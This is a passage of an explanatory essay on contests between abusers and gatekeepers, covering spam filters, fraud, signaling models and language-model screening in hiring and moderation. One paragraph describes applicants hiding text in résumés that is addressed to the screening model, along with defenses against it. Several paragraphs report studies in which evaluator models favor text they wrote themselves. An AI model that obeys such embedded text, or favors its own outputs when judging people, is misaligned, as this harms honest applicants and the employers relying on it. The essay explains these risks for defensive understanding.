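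They also lied to the card networks. When the study began in 2010, pharmacies labeled close to 90% of their payments correctly as medicine. That share fell quickly after Visa classed online medicine sales as high-risk in June 2011, and by mid-2012 about 70% of payments carried a false label such as cosmetics or groceries. One software seller ran its payments through a Spanish car rental company. Sellers who tried PayPal or Bitcoin instead of cards had little success.

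These numbers are limited because McCoy and colleagues used only Visa cards and bought at irregular intervals. Sellers who had learned to recognize test buyers may also have refused the researchers while still serving real customers, so the table may overstate how many sellers had stopped trading. The method also works only on attackers who sell things to willing buyers by card. Someone who sends phishing emails or threatens to publish private photographs doesn't need a merchant account.

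### Removing the opportunity

A defender can sometimes close off a method for everyone, as happened when Microsoft blocked macros in Office files from the internet and when the open proxies were closed. Both measures removed the need to judge each item and forced attackers to switch to other methods.

Code signing and app stores still let people distribute software, but make them identify themselves first. With code signing, a company checks a software publisher's identity and issues a digital certificate, which the publisher uses to sign each program. Windows can then show the publisher's name and warn users about unsigned programs. If the publisher turns out to distribute malware, the issuer can revoke the certificate. App stores also review each app, and can remove all of a developer's apps at once by closing the developer's account.

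These checks are only as reliable as the identity behind them, and people can buy identities. Malware authors have signed programs with certificates stolen from real companies or obtained through shell companies. Levchenko and colleagues found the same trade around merchant accounts, where one provider advertised "ready-made shell companies already incorporated, immediately available". A shell company still costs more than a repacked file, and it takes time to set up if none are for sale.

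The benefit of app review is hard to measure. Apple and Google publish yearly counts of the apps they rejected and the developer accounts they closed. A rising count could mean that the store is catching a larger share of bad apps or that people are submitting more of them, and neither company can count the ones it missed. The macro figures are better evidence because Proofpoint tracked attackers' methods before and after the change.

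### Defenses that faded

CAPTCHAs require a little human attention from anyone who opens an account or posts a comment, so spammers hired people to solve them. Solvers earned nearly $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs in 2007, according to Rao and Reiley, and about $1 per thousand in 2009. If a spammer can send 1,000 messages from each webmail account before the provider closes it, the CAPTCHAs cost $10 per million messages at the 2007 wage and $1 at the 2009 wage. Storm earned about $4 per million messages, so that drop would have been enough to make a losing campaign profitable.

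Costs for honest users did not fall in the same way. Someone who needs ten seconds to solve a CAPTCHA and values their time at $25 an hour spends about 7 cents' worth of time, roughly 70 times what the spammer pays in the later market. Harder puzzles would have raised both costs.

Proof of work was an attempt to limit spam by making the sender's computer solve a mathematical puzzle for every message. The puzzle takes some seconds of processing time, but the receiver can check the answer almost instantly. Economists would call the solved puzzle a costly signal, an act that provides evidence about senders because unsuitable ones find it too expensive. Someone who writes twenty emails a day would hardly notice the delay, while a spammer who sends millions would need a great many computers.

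But spammers had many hijacked computers, which other people paid for. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable and, separately, to hold back a spammer using hijacked machines, and got similar answers. They then looked at the mail that customers of a large internet provider actually sent, and found that at that difficulty a significant number of honest customers could not have kept sending as much as they did.

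If a computer must solve a ten-second puzzle for each message, it can send 8,640 messages a day. A botnet of 100,000 computers can still send 864 million a day. A club that mails a newsletter to 100,000 members from a single machine would need almost twelve days.

Challenge-response systems hold each message from an unknown sender and automatically ask the sender to confirm it, for instance by clicking a link. Spammers rarely answer, but they usually forge the sender's address, so the requests go to strangers who never wrote anything. Shops that send automatic receipts don't answer either. If both correspondents use such a system, each system may hold the other's request, and the original message isn't delivered. The method probably kept spam out for the people who used it, but it would have been a nuisance for everyone if most people had used it.

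Takedowns also had short-lived effects. In November 2008, network operators cut off McColo, an American hosting company whose customers included the operators of several large botnets. Spam worldwide fell by more than half almost at once, but returned to its old level within months. Levchenko and colleagues point to individual successes in taking down domain names, such as cooperation with the registrar eNom, but their earlier work had found that spammers were very agile in getting around such actions. McCoy and colleagues note that a seller could replace a suspended domain within minutes for a few dollars.

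### Why cost alone doesn't explain it

The table sorts the defenses roughly by how much trouble it gave attackers to replace what they lost.

| What the defense blocked | Replacement | Did the defense last? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of a message | Seconds | Only with constant retraining |
| Address of a sending machine | A fraction of a cent to 13 cents | Yes |
| CAPTCHA-protected account | A tenth of a cent for the puzzle by 2009 | Faded |
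| Domain name | About $1, and minutes | Takedowns faded; a sender's record of complaints still helps |
| Hosting company for a botnet's controls | Months | Faded when the operators had moved |
| Bank that accepts card payments | Weeks, and sometimes over $1 million | Yes against software sellers; pharmacies adapted |

The cases at the bottom of the table fit the rule fairly well, and the pharmacies fit better than they seem to. Their market was larger and more profitable than the market for pirated software, according to McCoy and colleagues, so they could afford more moves. The price of a replacement matters relative to what the attacker can earn before losing it again. A $1 domain is too expensive for someone selling pills by mass email but a trivial expense for someone emptying bank accounts.

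Blacklists kept working even though spammers could get new addresses cheaply, because blocking each address took even less effort and needed no human judgment. Takedowns require more work, since someone has to gather evidence and persuade a company, often in another country, to act. Taking down spammers' domains one at a time failed, but a mail provider that automatically lowers its trust in a domain after a few complaints can do so as fast as spammers buy new ones.

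Proof of work failed for another reason. It would have required enough computation to matter, but honest senders would have had to do it too, and spammers could have done theirs on other people's hijacked computers. With authentication records, an honest business makes some effort once and keeps the benefit of its good reputation, while a spammer has to start again with each new domain.

Some defenses, such as Mason's SpamAssassin rule, also lasted because the people who could have defeated them cheaply probably didn't bother.

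Content filters are the clearest exception, since attackers can change wording more easily than anything else. They kept working because providers constantly retrain them on spam that recipients report, and because checks on the sender, which take less computing, remove most of the mail first. Gmail's current filter includes a language model that its engineers trained on phishing, malware and spam. Wen (2024) writes in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that this model reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than before and blocks 20% more spam, and that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If the 20% applied to all spam, Gmail would have stopped only about 83% before the new model, which is hard to believe given that it let through only 0.007% of Storm's pharmacy spam in 2008. The 20% probably refers to a narrower kind of spam, or partly reflects a growing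 volume.

The number of scams that users reported is a more useful measure, because it reflects what got past the filters. In the first month of the 2024 holiday season, users reported 35% fewer scams than a year earlier, even though the volume of mail had surged. They might also have reported a smaller share of the scams they saw, and Wen credits several new features for the drop, not just the language model. On December 18, he expected a second wave of attacks around then, as scammers adjusted to the new defenses.

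## Where do contests between senders and gates settle?

Wen expected scammers to adjust to Gmail's new defenses within weeks, and Google would presumably have adjusted in turn. An exchange like this can go on for decades and still settle, in the sense that the share of bad items getting through stays roughly level while both sides keep changing their methods. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps work out when and where a contest settles. Computer scientists and economists have built several models of these contests, and the models differ mostly in who moves first and what each side knows.

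### A filter that expects disguises

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam as a game between a spammer and the designer of a Bayesian filter like Graham's. The spammer knows the filter's word scores and makes the lowest-cost changes that bring a message under the threshold. If those changes cost more than delivery is worth, the spammer leaves the message unchanged.

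For each message that looks innocent, the designer's new filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that a spammer would have turned into that message. If the total is high enough, the filter treats the message as spam, so a message with just enough innocent words to pass the old filter becomes suspicious.

Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 genuine messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. They set the value of delivery so that a spammer would add or replace up to 20 words.

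| Spammer's move | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the filter that expects disguises |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | Not tested |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter missed every padded message, while the new filter did as well as if no messages had been padded. The new filter also blocked at most one genuine message, while the ordinary filter blocked two.

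When both sides kept playing, they never reached an equilibrium. The spammer added the words that the filter counted as most innocent, and the retrained filter stopped counting them as innocent. The spammer then dropped them, so they looked innocent again after the next retraining. The filter's results alternated between two levels, both much better than the ordinary filter's. Dalvi and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists in the special case where each change either reduces the spammer's payoff by a fixed amount or is impossible, and left the general question open.

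The model's weakest assumption is that each side knows everything about the other. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic for the attacker, but they also found efficient ways to reverse-engineer simple filters, and TheMailer's trial and error serves the same purpose. The assumption is a bigger problem for the designer. The new filter is designed as if every spammer who could profit from a disguise had used one. Its formula therefore gives a probability of zero to crude spam that the sender could easily have disguised, and the filter lets it through. Real spammers are often careless, and many kept sending spam that SpamAssassin had long been able to catch, so a real filter would have to look for both disguised and undisguised spam.

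### A published rule and the price of meeting it

Spammers react to filters that designers would rather keep secret, but schools, lenders and employers often have to publish their rules. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that favours children from homes with many books because they do better. Parents can respond by buying an attic full of unread books. In the paper's model, the gatekeeper publishes a rule, and each person then changes what the gatekeeper sees if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes. The gatekeeper knows what each change would take, so it can choose the rule that works best after everyone has reacted.

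That rule is usually stricter than the obvious one. Suppose 1,000 applicants have true scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those above 50 are qualified. Acceptance is worth 20 hours of work to each of them, and each hour spent polishing an application raises its score by one point without making the applicant better at the job. If the threshold is 50, the 200 unqualified applicants with true scores between 30 and 50 polish their way in. If the threshold is 70, nobody below 50 finds polishing worthwhile, but qualified applicants between 50 and 70 have to polish to get in.

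So far no qualified applicant fails, though some now have to polish their applications to pass when they once didn't. But some people don't polish, because they don't know that others do, think it's dishonest, or don't have time. The table uses an assumed share of one applicant in five for this group.

| Published threshold | Unqualified people who pass | Qualified people who fail | Average cost to qualified people who polish |
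|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 160 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 80 | 20 | 5 |
| 70 | 0 | 40 | 10 |

The gate makes the fewest mistakes with a cutoff of 70, and all 40 of those mistakes are rejections of qualified people who sent in their true scores. The higher cutoff works better only because most people polish their scores. If more than half sent in their true scores, the gate would make fewer mistakes with a cutoff of 50.

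Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, proved a general version. Under broad assumptions about how hard it is to raise a score, the most accurate threshold is never below the one that would be best if nobody reacted, and any gain in accuracy over that lower threshold increases the burden on qualified people. They also showed that the burden can fall hardest on groups who are already worse off. If gaining a point were twice as hard for some of the applicants above, those with true scores between 50 and 60 would no longer reach 70. Milli and colleagues recommend that institutions weigh this burden and often choose a threshold between the two.

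Hardt and colleagues assume that the gate knows what changes cost, but their method can work with a poor estimate. In a test on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, it beat a standard classifier even when their estimate of spammers' costs was well off. Their assumption that a change never makes anyone more suitable is more doubtful. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) argues that this is often too strict, because the same effort can raise someone's score and make them more suitable, as when someone learns a language to list it as a skill.

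Text is a problem because polishing it now takes so little effort. If a language model cuts the effort of raising a score to a tenth of what it was, every applicant in the example can reach 100, and no threshold separates them.

### Signals that only the right people can afford

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains what a gate loses when that happens. In its example, some workers produce 1 and others 2, and employers can't tell which is which. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones half as much. Employers decide to pay 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to everyone else. If *y*\* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers find the education worth its cost. Education is then a costly signal of productivity, and because new hires turn out as expected, employers have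 no reason to change the rule.

A letter tailored to one job can work in the same way. Suppose getting on the shortlist is worth 100 to an applicant, and writing a tailored letter takes time and effort worth 40 to a strong applicant and 120 to a weak one. A strong applicant who writes gains 60, and a weak one would lose 20, so only the strong write. An employer who shortlists everyone with a tailored letter gets only strong applicants, even without reading the letters closely.

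Now a language model cuts the cost to 1 for everyone. Strong and weak applicants both gain 99 by writing, so they all write. If one applicant in five is strong, so is one in five on the shortlist, the same as if the employer had drawn names at random. The letter can still give facts that the employer can check, but writing one is no longer evidence that an applicant is strong.

| What the letter costs | Strong applicant | Weak applicant | Who writes |
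|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 40 | 120 | Only the strong |
| With some help | 10 | 30 | Everyone |
| With some help, and the employer asks for four times as much | 40 | 120 | Only the strong |
| Language model does it all | 1 | 1 | Everyone |

The signal fails once both costs fall below 100, even if it still costs weak applicants three times as much as strong ones, as in the second row. The employer can restore it by asking for more writing, as in the third row, but strong applicants then go back to spending 40. In the last row the costs are equal, so no amount of extra writing helps.

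This inflation also appears in recent models. In Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), *AI and the Market for Signals*, workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own. Purchases by weaker workers raise the standard that stronger ones must meet to stand out, so the strongest may work harder than they did before AI. Once AI output becomes cheap enough, effort collapses and the signal becomes uninformative. In Vaccari (2026), *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, companies selling AI assistance can profit from helping weaker applicants imitate stronger ones, because the stronger ones then buy more help to stay ahead.

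Vaccari's applicants can also take a supervised work trial, in which AI can't do the work for them. Strong applicants find it easier to do well than weak ones, and this advantage is larger in a trial than in writing, so the employer learns something from even a little more supervised evidence. But the employer can run only so many trials. Cetemen and Ozdenoren report that the ACCA, an accountancy body, chose a similar remedy by moving its exams to test centers wherever it could from March 2026.

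Spence called it his critical assumption that abler people find a signal easier to send. That may not hold for letters, because some excellent engineers presumably found them harder to write than mediocre ones did. The employer must also learn how people turn out. Spence notes that wrong beliefs can last if they never lead to evidence against them, and an employer rarely finds out how the people it turned away would have done.

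### When the reviewers adapt too

The gate in these models always does its best. Real gatekeepers get tired, and they can also save effort by handing the work to a machine. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, model a scientific field in which both authors and reviewers choose how much care to take. A share *x* of authors write papers designed to get accepted, and the rest do exploratory work whose reception is less certain. A share *y* of reviews are cursory, relying on cheap signs of merit such as presentation and familiar structure, and the rest are careful. People on each side gradually copy whatever pays better:

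*dx*/*dt* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*α* + *βy*)

*dy*/*dt* = *ρy*(1 − *y*)(*γ* + *κx*)

The last bracket in each line is the advantage of the less careful choice. For authors, *α* is the advantage of writing for acceptance when all reviews are careful, and *β* is how much that advantage grows as cursory reviews take over. For reviewers, *γ* is the advantage of cursory reviewing when all authors explore, and *κ* is how much that advantage grows as more authors write for acceptance, for instance because those authors submit more papers. The number *ρ* is how fast reviewers adjust compared with authors.

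There are two stable outcomes if *β* and *κ* are positive and

*α* < 0 < *α* + *β* and *γ* < 0 < *γ* + *κ*.

The field can settle in two ways if authors do better by exploring when every review is careful and by writing for acceptance when every review is cursory, and if reviewers do better by reviewing carefully when all authors explore and cursorily when none do. It ends up with either careful reviews and exploratory work or cursory reviews and papers written to pass them. In both cases, neither authors nor reviewers gain by changing their behavior alone.

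Liu and colleagues illustrate this with made-up numbers. Careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of those written for acceptance, and cursory reviewers do the reverse. Acceptance is worth 1, and producing a paper subtracts 0.2 from the payoff if it is exploratory and 0.1 if it is written for acceptance. That makes *α* = 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 and *β* = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so authors prefer to write for acceptance once *y* passes −*α*/*β*, or 25%. With *γ* = −0.2 and *κ* = 0.4, reviewers prefer to be cursory once *x* passes 50%.

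If both shares start below these tipping points, the field becomes careful, and if both start above them, it becomes cursory. If only one is above, the shares move in opposite directions and the outcome depends on which crosses its tipping point first. Solving the equations for four starting points gives:

| Start: authors writing for acceptance, cursory reviews | Reviewers adjust at a quarter of authors' speed | Equal speed | Reviewers four times as fast |
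|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10% | Careful | Careful | Careful |
| 30%, 40% | Cursory | Careful | Careful |
| 70%, 10% | Careful | Careful | Cursory |
| 80%, 80% | Cursory | Cursory | Cursory |

When reviewers adjust quickly, it helps in the second row, where they are becoming more careful, but does harm in the third, where they are becoming less careful.

Reviewers accept 65% of papers in both outcomes, so publication counts would not distinguish them. If a paper written for acceptance has 60% of the scientific value of an exploratory one, the total value is 40% lower in the cursory outcome. Recovering from it takes a large intervention. With these numbers, the field recovers if reviewers receive a lasting reward above 0.2 for careful work, or if outside experts carefully assess more than 75% of submissions. A temporary reward can also work if it lasts until the field is past the tipping point.

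If authors who write for acceptance produce two papers in the time an exploratory author produces one, *α* rises to 0.25. Writing for acceptance is then the better strategy even when every reviewer is careful, so the careful outcome is no longer stable.

Nobody has measured these parameters, and Liu and colleagues present the model as a warning about a mechanism, not a forecast. The result depends most on their assumption that *κ* is positive, meaning that a flood of weak submissions makes reviewers less careful. In email, *κ* has mostly been negative. More spam gives a provider more reason to filter, and SpamAssassin's developers seemed to respond to a kind of spam once it became common. When *β* is positive and *κ* negative, the model has no pair of stable outcomes, and the two shares can circle a middle point indefinitely, much as Dalvi and colleagues' spammer and filter did. Email and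 peer review probably differ because a mail provider loses customers if it filters badly, whereas a volunteer reviewer gains little from spending an evening reading carefully.

### Five resting points

The models and the history of spam, fraud and malware suggest that a contest can settle into any of five states until costs or technology change. A gate can be in more than one of these states at once.

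**Low but persistent abuse.** The gate stops most bad items, but a small share keeps getting through, as has been true of email for years. This outcome requires that checking an item costs the gate very little, that the gate soon learns about its mistakes, and that attackers can't easily change some of the evidence it uses. The gate's owner stops tightening the filter when the loss of good mail would outweigh the benefit of blocking more spam. Attackers stop improving their disguises when the improvement costs more than it earns. Some spam is therefore likely to remain. The remaining senders are those who can break even when almost nothing gets delivered, so a better filter should leave fewer attackers, but those left should be more harmful, such as fraudsters instead of pill sellers.

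In **displacement**, attackers switch to a method the gate doesn't cover. This happens when the defender controls only one of their methods and another is still profitable. Suppose a fraudster clears $10 per thousand attempts with one method and $8 with the next best. Blocking the first method completely costs the fraudster only $2 per thousand attempts. Attackers who gave up Office macros had a close substitute in shortcut files, but sellers of pirated software had none, and most of them shut down.

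**The signal stops being informative.** Senders keep producing what the gate requires, although it no longer separates good from bad. This can only happen if the signal costs even unsuitable senders less than passing is worth to them, and the gate has little reason to drop the requirement. In Spence's account, if employers take a missing qualification as a bad sign, everyone gets the qualification and employers learn nothing from it. In the letter example, each applicant keeps paying 1 because leaving the letter out would cost much more. The gate loses more than the applicants do. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) simulated a freelance market in which applications were worthless as signals and found that employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often. Employers who notice may turn to other evidence, and *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) reports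 that they did so on the same platform.

**Access by identity or reputation.** The gate judges mainly who the sender is. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) shows how making the best use of its evidence can lead a gate to do this. The employer in the model sees each applicant's record and can also ask for reports, such as a cover letter or a take-home task, that applicants can inflate. Some are much better at inflating than others, and Qian and Yu assume that this skill is unrelated to how well they would do the job. As the differences in this skill grow, the best hiring rule approaches ignoring the reports and ranking people by their records. If weaker candidates gain the most from AI, as some studies suggest, the assumption fails and the result may not hold.

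Such a gate is hard on newcomers. Qian and Yu's best simple rule hires applicants with strong records directly and gives some of the others the option of going through a demanding report. That route fills a smaller share of jobs as the differences grow. Replacing an identity also has to cost an attacker more than they can earn from it, as replacing a $1 domain did for pill sellers.

**Closure or rationing** means that the gate stops accepting items from strangers or limits how many each sender may submit. This makes sense when judging an item costs more than the average item is worth and the gate has no cheap way to sort items first. Reading all of *Clarkesworld*'s 500 machine-written and 700 legitimate stories in full, at $8.33 each, would have cost $14.28 per legitimate story.

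*Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (Pal and Park, 2026) shows how closure can sustain itself. In its model, applicants choose between studying a field deeply and using AI to produce papers without understanding them. Recruiters see how many papers an applicant has and whether they passed an interview, which shallow applicants fail with probability *τ*. If papers alone don't justify a hire, one equilibrium is that nobody studies deeply and nobody gets hired. Recruiters then assume that anyone who passes the interview is a lucky shallow applicant, so studying deeply doesn't help an applicant get hired.

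In another equilibrium, the most promising applicants study deeply, and recruiters hire those who have many papers and pass the interview. This requires that a job's value multiplied by *τ*, the share of shallow applicants the interview catches, be at least the extra effort of deep study, measured in the same units. If the job is worth 100 and the extra effort is 30, the interview has to catch at least 30% of shallow applicants. Recruiters must also value understanding enough to risk hiring the shallow applicants the interview misses. Both equilibria can exist under the same conditions, so a better interview makes the good outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it.

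A milder remedy is to limit how much each person can send. Pal and Park mention that arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, now accepts only two submissions per person per month. A quota like this barely affects most honest senders, since few of them write that much, and it hurts people who rely on volume. But it works only if the gate can tell people apart. Otherwise a heavy sender opens more accounts, and the gate has to start checking identities after all.

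## How does a language model differ from the filters that came before it?

The history of spam, fraud and malware applies only partly to language models. The operator of a language model can change its rules much faster than SpamAssassin's developers could, but senders can practice on the same models in private. Larger differences come from the new uses of gatekeepers, such as screening job applicants. Most applicants are honest, employers almost never find out whom they rejected by mistake, and legislators have begun to require explanations, which nobody required of spam filters.

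### New rules without new examples

To change the rule a conventional classifier has learned, people have to write new guidelines, relabel thousands of items, and train and test the classifier again. With a language model, the operator only has to edit the policy. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) claims that this cut the cycle of policy changes "from months to hours". OpenAI was promoting its own product, but older filters could be slow to change. SpamAssassin, for example, took until 2007 to catch the main kind of spam from 2004.

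The operator may not need real examples of a new violation either. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) describes a system in which one model describes a video, image or post in words and a second model uses that description to decide whether the content breaks the policy. When the researchers trained the second model without any real violating examples, its F1 score on violations was within 0.2% of the score of a model trained on the full data.

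According to *Case as Judge* (2026), even small changes in a policy's wording or presentation can change decisions about the same content. An edit aimed at one trick could therefore let through items that the model used to stop, much as SpamAssassin's 2009 release missed old spam that the 2007 release had caught. *Case as Judge* proposes keeping a collection of decided cases and judging each new item by a vote among the most similar ones. The operator then changes the policy by relabeling cases, which makes decisions steadier but brings back some of the labeling work.

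Language models also make many mistakes when they apply several policies at once. On OpenAI's internal test of this, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. The scores are probably this low because an answer counts as correct only if it is right under every policy.

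Rewriting a policy lets defenders respond faster, but only after someone has noticed the new trick. In the terms Facebook's engineers use, it shortens the Detect phase but not the Attack phase. It therefore helps most where users complain quickly, as in email, and least where nobody complains.

### Judging meaning and giving reasons

A Bayesian filter can use only the words it has counted, whereas a language model can recognize a sales pitch in unfamiliar words, or identify "led a team of six" as evidence of management experience. This should defeat crude disguises such as misspelling, although padding with innocent text still worked against an AI mail filter in 2026.

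In hiring, models agree closely about who is qualified. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had nine models score 500 pairings of a real CV with a real job advertisement. The models' rankings of the candidates had an average agreement of 0.91, where 1 means identical rankings. Nobody checked the scores against recruiters' judgments or later performance, so the models could agree and still be wrong.

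Style also affected the scores. When the models saw only a cover letter, they rewarded similarity to the job advertisement most, almost three times as strongly as readability, the next strongest feature. They also scored letters with longer words higher. An applicant can improve all of these without becoming a better candidate, so the models' grasp of meaning stops the easiest tricks but leaves many others.

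A language model can also write down its reasons, whereas a word-counting filter can only list scores. An operator can use the model's reasons to find a badly worded rule. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* warns that the model's raw reasoning is for developers and safety specialists, not for general users. Techdirt's *OpenAI Says GPT-4 Is Great For Content Moderation* doubted that GPT-4 would answer accurately when a reviewer asked why it had made a decision. A model asked afterwards gives a plausible reason, which may not be what determined the outcome. Reasoning written before the verdict is better evidence, but it is still unlikely to mention that short words counted against a letter.

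### Practicing on a public model

Employers who use a commercial language model lose the protection that Graham saw in giving every user a separate filter. An applicant can have the same model, or a similar one, score a draft, then revise it until the score stops rising. Facebook could hide failures from phishers because they had to test their messages on Facebook, but an employer can't do this to an applicant who practices elsewhere. The employer can keep its policy secret, but anyone with an account can find out what the model generally rates highly.

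Pagan and colleagues had eleven models each write a letter for every candidate and measured how far the evaluators agreed on which letters were best. Agreement was 0.63 when the evaluators saw only the letter and 0.27 when they also saw the CV. A letter tuned on one model should therefore do fairly well with other models that read only letters, but much less well with those that also read CVs.

The other new weakness is that the model reads its instructions and the item as one text, as in the system that Liu and colleagues describe. A Bayesian filter treats every word as evidence, so an item can at most lower its own score, but a language model may treat part of the item as an instruction. Some applicants have already hidden text for the model in their résumés. The nearest precedent is malware that attacks the scanner inspecting it. Operators can mark where the item begins and ends, tell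 the model to treat it only as material to judge, and run a separate check for text addressed to the model, but none of these defenses is reliable enough on its own.

Both weaknesses let senders adapt faster. Practice probably matters more, because it is easy and hard to detect, and most people don't consider it dishonest.

### Models prefer text written by models

Spam filters learned to treat the output of spammers' software as suspicious, whereas language models tend to favor the output of the tools that senders use. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested this with 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. The researchers removed the short summary at the top of each résumé, had a model write a new one from the rest, and then had the same model choose the better of the two without being told who wrote them.

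The researchers measured self-preference bias as how often a model chose its own summary minus how often it chose the human one. After adjustment for measurable differences in the writing, the bias was between 67% and 82% for the larger models. At 82%, a model picked its own summary about 91% of the time. Small models had much weaker biases, such as 28% for Mistral-7B. Better writing doesn't fully explain the result, since the three models compared with human judges preferred their own summaries even where the judges thought the human one was better.

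Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. In each pool, five candidates appeared twice, once with a human summary and once with the model's, and the model chose four of the ten entries. Entries with its own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the list than those with human summaries. At 60%, they would take about 2.5 of the four places instead of two.

The researchers also tried two remedies. In one, they told the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the other, they combined its vote with those of two small models that had little self-preference.

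| Model that judges | Bias with no remedy | Told to ignore the source | Votes with two small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

Voting reduced the bias more, but two weak models can outvote the strong one, so the decisions may be worse in other ways.

The experiment probably overstates the effect on real hiring. In the main test, the models had to choose between two descriptions of the same person with no other information, while a real gate compares different people with different records. The preference was also inconsistent when both summaries came from models. GPT-4o, for instance, preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own.

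Pagan and colleagues ran a more realistic test with newer models, which made 414,000 evaluations and scored each application from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letter, letters by the most favored writing model scored 0.45 points above the average letter for the same candidate, and letters by the least favored scored 0.53 below it. When the evaluators also saw the CV, the largest gain fell to 0.12 points. With the CV included, DeepSeek V4 Flash favored its own letters the most, by 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did not favor its own.

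To see who would lose a place, the researchers split each job's 50 candidates into a stronger and a weaker half by CV, gave each half letters from a different model, and counted how many weaker candidates moved into the top 25. In the worst pairing, where the stronger half used a small free model and the weaker half used DeepSeek V3.2, about two of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places. But about two also lost their places when everyone used the same model, because the scores vary randomly. All the letters came from models, so the test doesn't show what happens to people who write their own.

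This moves hiring toward the outcome where the signal stops being informative. If the gate marks down people who write their own letters, they have a reason to use a model too, even if they don't want to. Employers can weaken that pressure by giving more weight to the CV or ignoring letters.

### Many gates using one model

When many gates use the same model, they make the same mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can make hiring worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their analysis, two firms each hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both firms. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

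In a simplified example, one applicant is outstanding. A recruiter recognizes her 60% of the time and the algorithm 80% of the time. Two recruiters make independent mistakes, but two firms using the same algorithm either both find her or both miss her. If both firms find her, the one that picks first hires her. The table gives the chance that a firm hires her.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses a recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
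|---|---|---|
| A recruiter | 42% | 36% |
| The algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 40% chance of hiring her, compared with 42% when both used recruiters, and the chance that either firm hires her falls from 84% to 80%. In this example, the trap exists only if the algorithm's accuracy is between 75% and 84%. Below 75%, at least one firm does better to keep its recruiter, and above 84% the algorithm is better for everyone. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly natural conditions, for every level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that creates such a trap.

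Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed. More accurate models agreed more. The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of them were presumably unsuitable.

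Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, makes models more useful but also more alike. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten open models choose between pairs of invented candidates before and after post-training. Post-training made the models better at choosing by skills and experience. It also raised from 5.6% to 17.3% the share of candidates whom the models consistently rejected, and made the models less likely to pick older candidates.

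The best evidence from real employers concerns an older kind of algorithm. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of pymetrics, a vendor that screened 3.4 million applicants for 156 employers using online games instead of résumés. The vendor advised against 41.8% of applications on average. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% failed the screening for all of them, compared with about 3% if every position had rejected that average share independently. Among people who applied to ten, 4% failed for all of them, compared with about 0.02%. The real figures were also well above the paper's more careful baseline, which uses each position's own rejection rate. In an earlier experiment with 83,000 invented résumés sent to 108 large companies, the pattern of rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. Part of the difference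 may come from the vendor's rule that an applicant could play the games only once in 330 days, so one poor result counted against every application that followed.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that critics exaggerate the harm. Raghavan is one of the two researchers behind the 2021 result. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. A shared algorithm may change who those ten are, but Hedden and Raghavan argue that it doesn't clearly make any social group more likely to be excluded, and that it may be easier to check for discrimination. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) shows that the overall loss in a related model is limited and finds no grave risk.

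Those arguments concern who gets hired when applicants don't adapt. When senders do adapt, a shared model has another effect. Wording that gets past one gate probably gets past the others, so a sender who finds it once can use it many times. Email providers shared filters too, but Gmail also pooled its users' spam reports. Employers who share a model usually share its weaknesses but have no such reports.

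### Honest applicants and missing answers

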